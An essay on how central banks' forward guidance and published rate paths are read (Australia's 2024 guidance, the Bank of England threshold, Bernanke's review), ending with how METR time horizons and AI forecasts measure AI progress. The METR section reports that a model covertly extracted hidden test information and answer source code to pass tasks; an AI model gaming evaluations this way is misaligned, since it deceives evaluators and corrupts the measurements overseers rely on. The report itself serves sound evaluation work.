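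None of these is badly wrong, which is partly why the misreading spread so easily. People often take "not before" to mean "as soon as". A child told she can't have ice cream until she has eaten her dinner will expect ice cream afterwards, although nobody has promised any. The Bank's guidance also contained only one prominent number and gave no definite indication of what would happen once it was reached, so anyone wondering when rates would rise used that number.

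In *Everything you need to know about today's Inflation Report in three charts*, the journalist Conway told readers they "might well assume" from the Bank's new unemployment forecast that rates would rise at the end of 2014, but warned them not to be so sure. Carney had to make the same point, and called 7% unemployment a "way station".

Professional forecasters mostly understood that the Bank of England's 7% unemployment threshold was not a trigger for raising rates. The Bank's *Minutes January 2014* (2014) record that economists polled by Reuters had brought forward the date at which they expected unemployment to reach 7%, but had not changed their date for the first rate rise. If they had thought the threshold was a trigger, the two dates would have moved together. Markets did bring forward the expected rise by a few months, though this could have been a response to a stronger economy.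 The evidence that other people took the threshold for a trigger comes from headlines and the Bank's efforts to correct them, which show what the public was told more reliably than what it believed.

In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with looser guidance. It said that there was still spare capacity to use up before rates rose, and that rises would be gradual and stop well short of the pre-crisis average. The International Business Times reported that Carney defended the first version, saying it had given businesses confidence. According to Schembri and Globerman, the guidance with its threshold and knockouts came to seem too "convoluted" for financial markets.

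### One American sentence, two meanings

The Fed tied its guidance to dates before it tried a threshold. In August 2011 it gave a date of mid-2013, which it moved to late 2014 in January 2012 and to mid-2015 that September. In December 2012 it switched to its 6.5% unemployment threshold, on condition that projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5% and longer-term inflation expectations remained well anchored. The Bank of England adopted similar inflation conditions eight months later.

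A change of date can be read in two ways, a problem that a condition mostly avoids. When the Fed moved the date until which it expected to keep rates low from 2013 to 2014, people could conclude that the economy was in worse shape than they had thought, which was bad news and a reason to spend less. They could also conclude that the Fed had become more willing to keep rates low during a recovery, which was good news for borrowers and a reason to spend more.

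Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, found both readings among professional forecasters. They used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from the third quarter of 2011 to the end of 2012, when the Fed's guidance gave dates. Forecasters came to agree closely about the path of short-term rates but still disagreed about growth and inflation. For instance, two people might both have expected rates near zero in 2013, one because she thought the recovery would fail and the other because he thought the Fed would wait until it was secure. In the researchers' model, this mixture can greatly weaken the effect of guidance, because the people who hear bad news cut back while the others spend.

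People can agree about what a central bank will do and still disagree about what its guidance meant. Before 2007, forecasters mainly treated the Fed's signals as news about the economy, but after 2011 some of them treated the same kind of signal as a commitment.

Scholars have had the same difficulty. Schembri and Globerman classify the 2011 statement as Odyssean and write that the Fed "intended to keep" its rate at zero until at least mid-2013. But the original wording, which appears in their own table of the Fed's statements, was only a forecast of what economic conditions were likely to warrant. They also quote Charles Evans, one of the economists who introduced the Delphic and Odyssean labels, as questioning whether the public would have kept believing the Fed's date if inflation and the economy had accelerated in 2012.

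The Fed's guidance was never seriously tested as a promise. The Fed kept rates near zero until December 2015, two and a half years beyond the first date it had given, so anyone who had heard a promise had no reason to complain.

### How households use rate guidance

Most people never read a central bank's statement, so the effect of guidance on households depends on the few facts that reach them. *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2020) tested which facts matter with a randomised experiment on more than 25,000 Americans. The researchers gave groups different information about past, current and future inflation and interest rates, then asked people what they expected to happen to inflation, mortgage rates and unemployment.

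Information about interest rates this year and next strongly affected people's expectations, but adding projections for later years had no further effect. The RBA also cites the study's finding that guidance about interest rates influenced households for longer than guidance about the economy.

That last finding fits Australia well, where people remembered the message about interest rates but not the one about inflation and jobs. The result about distant years is harder to reconcile, because in early 2021 a rise in 2024 was about three years away. But participants in the experiment saw one fact once, whereas Australians heard "2024" for most of a year, and anyone choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage had a reason to think three years ahead.

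It is also possible that in 2021 many Australians heard only that rates would stay low for a long time, and learned the exact year from news coverage after the bank missed it. The RBA's evidence can't rule this out. If so, they came to see the guidance as a promise about a specific year only after the bank had failed to keep it.

### What turned conditions into promises

| | Australia, 2020–22 | Britain, 2013–14 | United States, 2011–12 |
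|---|---|---|---|
| What the guidance named | A condition and a year | An unemployment rate, with three escape clauses | A date, then an unemployment rate with two inflation conditions |
| Second policy that depended on the date | Yield target | None | None |
| Usual mortgage | Variable rate | Variable, or fixed for a few years | Fixed, often for 30 years |
| First rate rise | 20 months before the named year | More than three years after the threshold | Two and a half years after the first date |

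Conditional guidance seems most likely to become a promise in the public's eyes when it includes a date, because a date is easy to understand and anyone can tell whether the bank has kept to it. The British threshold was also a number, but journalists turned it into a date within hours because readers wanted to know when their payments would go up. The RBA cites research that found a high risk of misunderstanding when a central bank combines conditions with dates, since media and markets tend to focus on the date.

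Repetition probably helped turn the guidance into a promise in the public's eyes, though no one has measured its effect separately. The Australian board changed its wording several times in 2021, shifting the condition slightly each time but keeping the year, so a listener who caught only part of the message each month would have heard "2024" every time.

The yield target made the date more believable, because the RBA was spending money in line with it, and also harder to withdraw. More media-friendly wording would not have changed that, since even people who understood every condition would have seen the bank acting as though the date were fixed.

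Most people receive conditional guidance in the form journalists have shortened it to. *Bank of England* (Hern, 2013) ran under a headline that interest rates would stay low until unemployment dropped, which left no room for the Bank's escape clauses. Journalists would shorten almost any conditional sentence this way, so central banks have to expect it.

Borrowers also had money at stake. The RBA notes that the share of Australian housing loans at variable rates is among the highest in advanced economies, so a rise in the policy rate soon reaches most mortgage holders. Some had protected themselves with fixed-rate loans, which peaked at close to 45% of new housing lending in November 2021. The others had a grievance when the rate rose earlier than the guidance had suggested, and would understandably remember the guidance as a promise. The review does not report how many people borrowed more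 because of the guidance.

Whether rates rise earlier or later than the guidance suggested may matter as much as any of these. In Britain and the United States, rates stayed low for years beyond the threshold or date. People who had misheard the guidance as a promise of low rates got more than they expected, and those who had misheard it as a warning of a rise were pleasantly surprised. Only Australia's central bank raised rates earlier than its words had suggested. We therefore can't tell from these three cases whether British and American readers took the guidance less literally or never had cause to object.

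### When a central bank wants to be believed

There is a serious case that a central bank should want people to hear its guidance as a promise when interest rates are near zero. Of the three kinds of forward guidance that Adrian distinguishes, only a commitment about future rates provides extra stimulus when the bank can't cut any further, and it would not do so if everyone took it as only a forecast.

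In early 2020 the RBA's board expected to miss its inflation and employment goals for years, so it was reasonable to risk some embarrassment later in exchange for lower borrowing costs immediately. A commitment the bank could break without harm to itself would not have been worth much.

But this defence fits the Australian guidance badly. The bank's leaders said in public that they had made no pledge, while the board avoided talking about uncertainty so as not to weaken the message. They wanted people to borrow and spend as if the rate would stay low until 2024, while remembering that it might not. Adrian describes the three kinds of guidance as points on a continuum, and the RBA's statements combined two of them, with a conditional commitment in one sentence and a dated forecast in the next.

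The gain from such a distant date may also have been small. Standard economic models predict very large effects from promises about interest rates several years ahead, but Adrian cites work arguing that these effects are implausibly large. If that work is right, most of the benefit comes from the nearer years, and New Zealand gave up less than it might seem by promising one year ahead.

Adrian advises using commitments sparingly, tying them to the state of the economy and stating the escape clauses openly. An escape clause lets a bank legitimately raise rates when a supply shock, such as a surge in energy prices, pushes up inflation, but people need to know about the clause beforehand. The Bank of England published three escape clauses in 2013, but they appeared in none of that day's headlines quoted here.

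## Do published rate paths and scenarios avoid the misreading?

After its guidance about 2024 went wrong, the Reserve Bank of Australia decided against publishing a forecast of its own policy rate. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden have published one for years, and investors there seem to treat it as a forecast, even when it turns out badly wrong. There is much less evidence about households. Other central banks have turned to scenarios, which sound less like promises. But a scenario usually comes without a probability, so readers can't tell how seriously to take it.

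### Which interest rate to assume

Every inflation forecast assumes some path for the interest rate. A central bank can assume that the rate will stay where it is, follow the path financial markets expect, or follow the path the bank itself expects to choose.

In an invented example, the policy rate is 4%, and if it stayed there, inflation would be 2.4% in two years. Each percentage point added to the average rate over those two years lowers inflation at the end of them by 0.8 points. Markets expect the rate to average 5%, while the bank's policymakers expect 4.5%.

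| Assumed path | Average rate over two years | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4% | 2.4% |
| Market path | 5% | 1.6% |
| Bank's own path | 4.5% | 2.0% |

The bank has three forecasts based on one view of the economy. If it publishes the forecast that assumes the interest rates markets expect, as the Bank of England does, newspapers may report that the bank expects inflation to fall below target, though none of its policymakers believes this.

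Professional investors can work out what such a forecast implies. An inflation forecast of 1.6% based on the market's interest rate path suggests that the bank thinks the path is too high. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, says that the Bank's rate-setting committee traditionally sent signals to markets this way. This method has worked less well in the past decade, because the committee has more often published forecasts in which inflation approaches the target so slowly that the signal is ambiguous.

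The market path also has technical faults. The Bank averages market prices over a period that normally ends a week before the meeting, so the path is slightly out of date when the committee votes. If the decision surprises investors, market rates move and the forecast immediately becomes outdated. Market rates also reflect an average of possible outcomes, while the Bank's central forecast shows the most likely one. If investors see an 80% chance of a 4% rate and a 20% chance that a crisis will force it down to 1%, the market's figure is 3.4%, which matches neither outcome.

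In November 2022 this difference affected the headlines, because the Bank of England forecast a long recession using the market's rate path, which was probably higher than the committee expected. At the press conference, the governor said that the recession would be "much shallower" with a constant rate, and that the Bank's own view of the right rate was closer to the constant path than to the market's.

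The Bank has the same difficulty with government policy, since it normally assumes only what ministers have announced. In February 2021 it projected high unemployment because the scheme that paid furloughed workers' wages was officially due to end, although most people expected ministers to extend it. In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming the government would do nothing more about household energy bills. Bernanke blames conditioning assumptions for part of the Bank's inflation error at the end of that year.

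The choice of rate path may not matter much for accuracy. Bernanke cites a study by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, which found that the Bank's constant-rate and market-path forecasts were about equally accurate up to 2010. He argues that a published forecast should represent what policymakers currently think, however accurate the alternative. That is a fair requirement, because most readers assume that published forecasts already meet it.

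The economist Peter Westaway has pointed out one advantage of using the market path. People and firms base their decisions on the rates they expect, and share prices and the exchange rate already reflect those expectations. If forecasters use a different path, they also have to estimate how far those prices would jump in response.

### Three banks that publish their own path

*Communicating the Future Direction of Policy* (Witmer and Jain, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, describes how the three banks publish their rate paths. Each path covers three years and underlies the bank's published economic forecast.

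| | New Zealand | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | June 1997 | November 2005 | February 2007 |
| Who decides the path | Staff draft it and the policy committee owns it | The policy committee | The board, which looks for a path that most members can support |
| Band of uncertainty | No | Yes, before the pandemic | Yes |
| How often | With 4 of 7 decisions a year | With 4 of 8 | With all 5 |

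The Reserve Bank of New Zealand has defended the single line by saying it makes the forecast simpler to discuss and to connect to a story. That is true, but half of the members of the public in the UK experiment described earlier thought a bare line showed little uncertainty. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, stopped drawing fan charts when the pandemic began. BIS reports that Norges Bank has recently brought them back near the end of its own report, with plain lines at the front.

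A bank that chooses its own rate path will normally choose one that brings inflation back to target, so its inflation forecast usually ends near the target whatever the economic news. The news mainly changes the rate path. Witmer and Jain expect this in Canada, with shocks changing the path more than the forecasts for inflation and growth a year or two ahead. A published path is therefore likely to need frequent revision, even when the bank has made no mistakes.

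Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has had to make large revisions to its published rate paths. For much of the 2010s its paths turned upwards while it cut the rate from 2% in 2011 to −0.5% in 2016. In February 2022 its path showed no rise until the second half of 2024, but it raised the rate that April, more than two years early. By the end of 2022 the rate was 2.5%, while the February path had put it at zero. Australia's central bank raised its rate 20 months earlier than its guidance had indicated.

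Witmer and Jain describe one small test of whether investors treat a published scenario as a promise. In April 2022 the Riksbank published an alternative scenario with higher inflation and the policy rate it might set in response. By June, inflation was close to the scenario, but the Riksbank's new rate path was different from the one in the scenario. Markets reacted little, and Witmer and Jain suggest this was because the April report had warned that the actual response might differ. The episode lasted only two months, though, and with inflation surging, investors had many other reasons to revise their views of interest rates.

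Staff at the three central banks told Bernanke's team that the paths clearly influence market expectations, but that people view them as forecasts rather than promises, and that markets sometimes disagree with them. This is Bernanke's main answer to the fear that publishing a path amounts to making a promise. The staff have an obvious interest in believing that people don't see the paths as promises, but a market that took the path for a reliable promise would have no reason to price in a different one. As with the Fed's dots, investors could see the path as a promise and not believe it, but a bank is unlikely to suffer much for breaking a promise that investors doubted.

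Neither Bernanke nor Witmer and Jain looked at what Swedish, Norwegian or New Zealand households thought. This is a serious gap, because in Australia it was mainly the public, not investors, who took the guidance as a promise.

In Norway, the complaint is that the path changes too slowly. Norges Bank Watch, an annual outside review, found that markets understood Norges Bank's response pattern well (Norges Bank, 2024). In 2024 the bank kept its rate unchanged and hardly changed its path, and the reviewers judged that it acted much as markets expected (Norges Bank, 2025). But Leif Anders Thorsrud, a co-author of the review, told Robinson in *Norges' Forecast Rate Shifts Too Predictable* that the bank revises its path too slowly and predictably, because it gives too little weight to shocks from abroad and smooths the path too much.

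Predictable revisions are a fault. If investors can tell in March that the bank will lower its path in June, the March path was too high. Stockton suspected the same slowness to revise at the Bank of England, and Warsh has a similar complaint about Fed officials. So a bank can treat its published path as a promise even if it never made one.

In the MNI interview *Norges Head Sees No Risk Skew In Bank Rate Path*, Norges Bank governor Ida Wolden Bache called the bank's rate path "a very precise interest rate forecast". She meant that it stated the bank's central view exactly, with no hidden lean to one side, but an ordinary reader could easily have taken "precise" to mean "accurate". At the time, the bank thought the first cut would most likely come in the first quarter of 2025, but it came in June.

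### Canada's reasons for caution

The International Monetary Fund suggested in 2022 and 2023 that the Bank of Canada consider publishing a rate path. Witmer and Jain set out the case for it. Readers would see how much the inflation forecast assumes interest rates will stimulate or restrain the economy. They could also learn how the bank responds to news, which might make markets less volatile on decision days, and they could hold the bank to account.

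The first argument against publishing a rate path is that it may tell readers little. Bank of Canada staff already produce one for internal use, and the bank releases it five years later. Using data from 2000 to 2019, Witmer and Jain compared the changes in the policy rate that staff projected with the changes that followed. The projections had some predictive power over the next two quarters and little beyond that, and they were persistently too high. Averaging the path over two years, which would discourage readers from studying each small movement, still left large errors.

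This evidence concerns staff, who don't set the rate. Policymakers might do better because they know their own intentions, although Witmer and Jain say researchers have found similar results for other central banks, private forecasters and markets. If policymakers do no better, only about the first six months of a three-year line are informative, and readers can't tell from the line where that period ends. A band would show them, but only if they looked at it.

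The Bank of Canada's Governing Council decides by consensus. Its members can agree on an economic outlook without agreeing on a rate path, because several different paths would have about the same effect on the economy. To publish a path, they would have to settle that disagreement or publish the staff's path instead, which people might mistake for the council's view.

They also object that a path could draw public attention to interest rates and away from inflation, which the bank is supposed to control, and that many people might miss the conditions attached to it. Witmer and Jain recall that some observers took the Bank of Canada's pandemic commitment to low rates as unconditional and were surprised when the bank raised rates after inflation rose.

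Another objection is that investors might copy the bank's path instead of doing their own research, which could crowd out private information. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson has replied that this does little harm if the bank knows more than investors do. Canadian central bank staff seem to know something useful about roughly the next six months, so on that evidence his reply holds only for the near end of a path.

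Witmer and Jain, who write in their own name and not the bank's, prefer smaller steps. The bank could publish the average rate expected over two years, a survey of its senior advisers, or more scenarios. They also consider asking each adviser for probabilities instead of a single figure, which would fix the main weakness of the Fed's dots. But they doubt that the advisers would have evidence for the probabilities, and they worry that markets would look only at the most likely rate.

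### What Bernanke told the Bank of England

The Bank of England's governing body commissioned Bernanke's review in 2023, after inflation reached its highest level in decades. Bernanke found that the Bank had forecast about as badly as other central banks, so he spent little time on blame. His proposals on communication had three parts.

He wanted the Bank to drop the fan charts. He accepted past errors as a defensible starting point for their width, but found that the committee's adjustments to width and skew had "little or no explicit grounding in data or quantitative analysis", so the charts looked more exact than they were. The committee also drew the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically making them consistent, although a wider range for inflation ought to change the others. Making them consistent would take hundreds of simulations. Most of the journalists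 and market participants he interviewed thought the charts had little value even as a teaching device, since the media rarely showed them. He would have replaced them with a regular section, mostly in words, on past errors, their causes and the main risks.

The first of these criticisms is strong and fits the history of the fans, which were too wide before 2007 and too narrow and wrongly centred afterwards. The last is weaker, because if newspapers don't print the fan chart, they are unlikely to print a section on uncertainty either. McMahon and colleagues later found that people who do look at a fan chart learn something from it.

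Bernanke also wanted the Bank to put less weight on its central forecast. One forecast can't show why the committee chose one policy over another, because that requires a comparison. He advised the Bank to keep the market path for now, give a stronger warning when the committee disagreed with it, and cut back the figures in the summary it publishes with each decision.

The third part was scenarios, both for the committee's own discussions and, selectively, for the public. He described four uses:

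- comparing the likely effects of different interest rate paths
- showing what a specific shock would do, such as a jump in energy prices
- testing what happens if the committee is wrong about how the economy works
- working out afterwards how much of a forecast error came from the assumptions and how much from the forecasters' judgement

The last is perhaps the most useful. Staff rerun the old forecast with the actual oil price, interest rate and other assumptions. Any error that remains is the forecasters' own. This would test Taylor's defence that conditional forecasts fail mainly because their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

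He stopped short of recommending that the Bank publish its own rate path, but he sketched how it might, either by consensus or by taking the median of each member's named projection for one and two years ahead. He thought this would make policy more transparent and provide "powerful forward guidance", but he also saw that power as a drawback, since the committee may sometimes not want to give guidance. This fits slightly awkwardly with what staff elsewhere told him, that markets treat a path as only a forecast. If they do, it is less clear why a committee should fear publishing one in uncertain times, although a forecast can move markets a good deal even when nobody takes it as a promise.

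A month later, Bernanke added that the UK's committee has nine members against five or six in Scandinavia, which makes agreement harder, and that he expected the Bank to review the question within a couple of years (MNI, *Bernanke says it's "not a slam dunk" whether the BOE should publish*, 2024). The committee had debated the idea in 2006 and 2007 and decided it was too cumbersome, according to Central Banking. Ben Broadbent had also opposed publishing the Bank's internal projections when he was a deputy governor, according to MNI's *Bernanke review looks at BOE rate path scenarios*.

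Many economists who follow the Bank regretted this omission. Aikman and Barwell collected about 30 responses in *The Bernanke Review*. Jagjit Chadha thought it odd that Bernanke had not asked for rate paths or dots, and Jumana Saleheen wanted each member's forecasts published, since each member answers individually to Parliament. Adrian Pagan disagreed. He wrote that in Australia, once the central bank suggests a likely path, "it starts being treated as what will happen", and people base decisions on it.

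### What the Bank kept, and what other central banks do

In its reply on the day of the review, the Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all 12 recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but it left open whether scenarios could fully replace them and promised changes in stages. It said it used outside assumptions for interest rates because they were plausible on average and nobody would mistake them for the committee's endorsement. So the Bank had been using the market path partly to avoid the misreading that happened in Australia, even though this meant publishing forecasts its own committee sometimes didn't believe.

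By November 2026, two and a half years after the review, the Bank had added scenarios to its reports but had not removed the fan chart Bernanke wanted to eliminate. Its May 2025 report had one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation, and the November 2026 report again has two.

Other central banks have moved in much the same way. The BIS compared what 25 central banks with inflation targets or similar frameworks published in 2006, 2012, 2019 and 2025.

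| Format | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan charts | About 75% in 2019 | Almost 75% |
| Discussion of risks in words | About half in 2006 | Almost 70% |
| Scenarios | About 25% before the pandemic | About 45% |
| Descriptive guidance on future rates | More than 55% in the 2010s | 20% |
| Own rate path | Rising over the period | No more than a third |

As Bernanke wrote, some institutions have abandoned fan charts, but the total number publishing them has hardly changed. The big change is the decline of guidance in words. About half of the 25 banks now publish neither such guidance nor a rate path.

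BIS attributes the decline to changed circumstances. In the 2010s inflation was low, rates were near their floor, and a sudden need to raise them seemed unlikely, so a bank risked little by saying that rates would stay low. The inflation of 2021–22 made such statements riskier. BIS also says that the public often takes guidance as an unconditional commitment even when the bank explicitly ties it to economic conditions. It cites the Australian review for this, so the claim is not separate evidence. BIS did not measure whether readers understand paths and scenarios better than they understood the guidance.

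### The trouble with scenarios

Someone has to choose the scenarios, and central banks rarely publish more than one or two at a time. The BIS warns that this can draw attention to the chosen risks and away from others that matter just as much. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's committee, pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that the choice is "surely, even more ad hoc than the fan chart". This is a good reply to Bernanke, who condemned fan charts for being ad hoc. David Aikman asked whether committee members should choose as they please, or whether staff should use models to search for the shocks that would cause the most trouble.

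Bernanke would let the committee choose the scenarios and hold back any that might send a signal it doesn't want to send. That is understandable, since publishing a banking crisis scenario might help to start a crisis. But the published scenarios could then leave out the danger that worries the committee most, and readers would have no way of knowing. According to Witmer and Jain, the former Fed official William English worries that central banks trying to avoid alarm or political controversy may end up publishing formulaic scenarios.

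It is also hard to choose how severe a scenario should be. One close to the central forecast is fairly likely but not very informative, while one far from it is informative but may seem too unlikely to matter. When BIS built an example in which weak productivity pushed up inflation, it needed an unusually large run of bad shocks to make the illustration clear. The Bank of Canada has published both kinds of scenario. Its 2017 scenario of faster potential growth required no change in interest rates, while its July 2022 scenario of a wage-price spiral required very tight policy but was an extreme case. Witmer and Jain think readers would learn more about how the bank behaves from ordinary shocks that need a moderate response.

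The lack of probabilities makes both difficulties worse. Readers may think a bank considers a bad scenario more likely than it does, just because the bank has published it. Scenarios are also hard to check afterwards. Suppose a bank says that oil at $150 a barrel would mean 5% inflation. If oil stays at $100, nobody learns whether that was right. Aikman noted that one could at least check over many years whether outcomes fell inside a fan chart's bands as often as they should, but that nobody knows how to do the same for scenarios. Kate Barker, another former committee member, thought that fan charts had probably outlived their usefulness, but that scenarios are less suited to showing uncertainty about how a shock that has already happened will work through the economy. The surge in energy prices after 2021 was a shock of that kind.

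A scenario also needs an assumption about what the central bank will do, and that assumption can hide the danger the scenario is meant to show. BIS gives an example in which strong demand would add 2 percentage points to inflation for two years if the central bank did not respond. The bank raises its rate in response, which halves the effect. If the central forecast is 2%, the published scenario shows inflation at 3% instead of 4%. Some readers would see a modest overshoot and ask why the bank needs to raise rates at all, not realizing that inflation would reach 4% if it didn't.

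Many central banks avoid this by keeping the interest rate in the scenario the same as in the central forecast. The chart then shows the full danger, but it may suggest that the bank would let inflation rise, which could itself raise inflation expectations. The bank's response is also hard to predict. Staff usually work it out from a rule fitted to past decisions, and policymakers may depart from that rule, as the Riksbank's did in June 2022. The BIS suggests publishing the scenario twice, once with the policy response and once without it. Readers would then see how large the problem is and how much of it the bank expects to remove.

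## What do independent monitors and forecasters publish on AI progress, and how is it read?

Anyone can check a central bank's inflation forecast against the figure a statistics office later publishes. AI progress has no such official statistic, so organisations that follow it from outside the AI companies have had to invent their own measures or collect people's guesses about when a milestone will arrive. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

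### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimate it in three steps:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable times for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate.
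2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.

The curve is:

- p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 60% chance of success on a six-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is only about 1.2 hours, so the 12-hour figure is the wrong one for someone who needs the work done properly four times out of five.

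METR also publishes a 95% interval. It repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, refits the curve each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. The interval shows how much the figure depends on which tasks are in the test. But a model's true time horizon can't be observed, so nobody can check METR's intervals against outcomes as Bank of England staff checked their fan charts.

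METR's estimates have wide intervals. It put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR (2026), published in January, one of the original paper's main authors listed ways the estimates are misread. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

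### How much the analysis moves the figure

On 3 March 2026 METR removed a penalty from its curve-fitting that had mistakenly made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Later that month METR (2026) published tests of its other choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, with a corrected horizon of about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
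|---|---|
| Treat Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes | 12 hours falls to 9 |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 12 hours falls to about 7 |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

In the first row, the model gets a lower score for doing better because of how the curve is fitted. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope gently, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter length. The second row depends on a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on five public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

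These changes all lower the figure, but others raise it. METR's averages leave out attempts in which people failed a task. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR found that most reasonable choices keep the estimate within its published interval, and that the choice of tasks matters more than any of them. This is some reassurance about the interval, but not about the central estimate.

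### When the tasks run out

METR's test has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) released the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. If a model passes most of the long tasks, the test gives little evidence of where the model's limit is.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR gave Mythos a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The wording is unfortunate because "at least" suggests a lower bound, while the interval extends down to about half that figure.

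OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some attempts it covertly extracted information about the hidden tests used to score its work, and in one task it extracted the source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) published three results, one for each way of scoring the attempts that involved cheating.

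| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR was right to publish all three, because under the usual rule alone Sol would have looked slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, and readers would not have known how much the ranking depended on a scoring convention.

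METR has no fixed publication schedule. It published new results three times in February 2026, then added nothing to its chart between 8 May and August. It warns that it skips some models, so a gap in the chart does not mean a pause in progress. On 20 November it released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. For one of these, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR's rating for the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above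 the bar".

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's researchers regard the trend as more important than any one model's horizon, and the trend is also more robust. ErnestScribbler's changes shifted individual horizons considerably but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that makes every model's horizon 30% too long does not affect the doubling time.

The choice of years matters much more. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while an 89-day doubling time multiplies it by about 17. Newsroom America gives four months as the pace in METR's "original plot", without the seven-month figure or the years it covered.

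Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's January table had GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at an hour. A trend line that starts in 2023 includes the range where horizons grow more easily, so it probably makes progress in those years look a little faster than it was.

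### The Epoch index and METR's estimate for Anthropic

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch put the recent trend at about 14 points a year. A point has no everyday meaning, so few people will mistake an ECI of 167 for a statement about jobs, but readers also can't tell whether 14 points a year is a lot.

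Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR used in a 5 November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before the report. Scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Epoch's steady trend and METR's near-doubling don't necessarily conflict, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. An acceleration may therefore show up late in an index of public models.

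METR's overall judgement is wider than the statistical interval, as it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guesses that AI caused "perhaps" 80% of the speed-up. Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

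### Forecasters' dates

A collection of forecasters' dates for advanced AI looks like a dot plot. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes the closest equivalent. Its authors give medians under their own names, and anyone can open each forecast on the group's website, inspect its assumptions and try different ones. This is close to what Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want from the Fed.

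| Forecaster | Event | Median or forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | April 2026 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (previously early 2032) | April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | August 2026 |
| All the AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 |
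| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |

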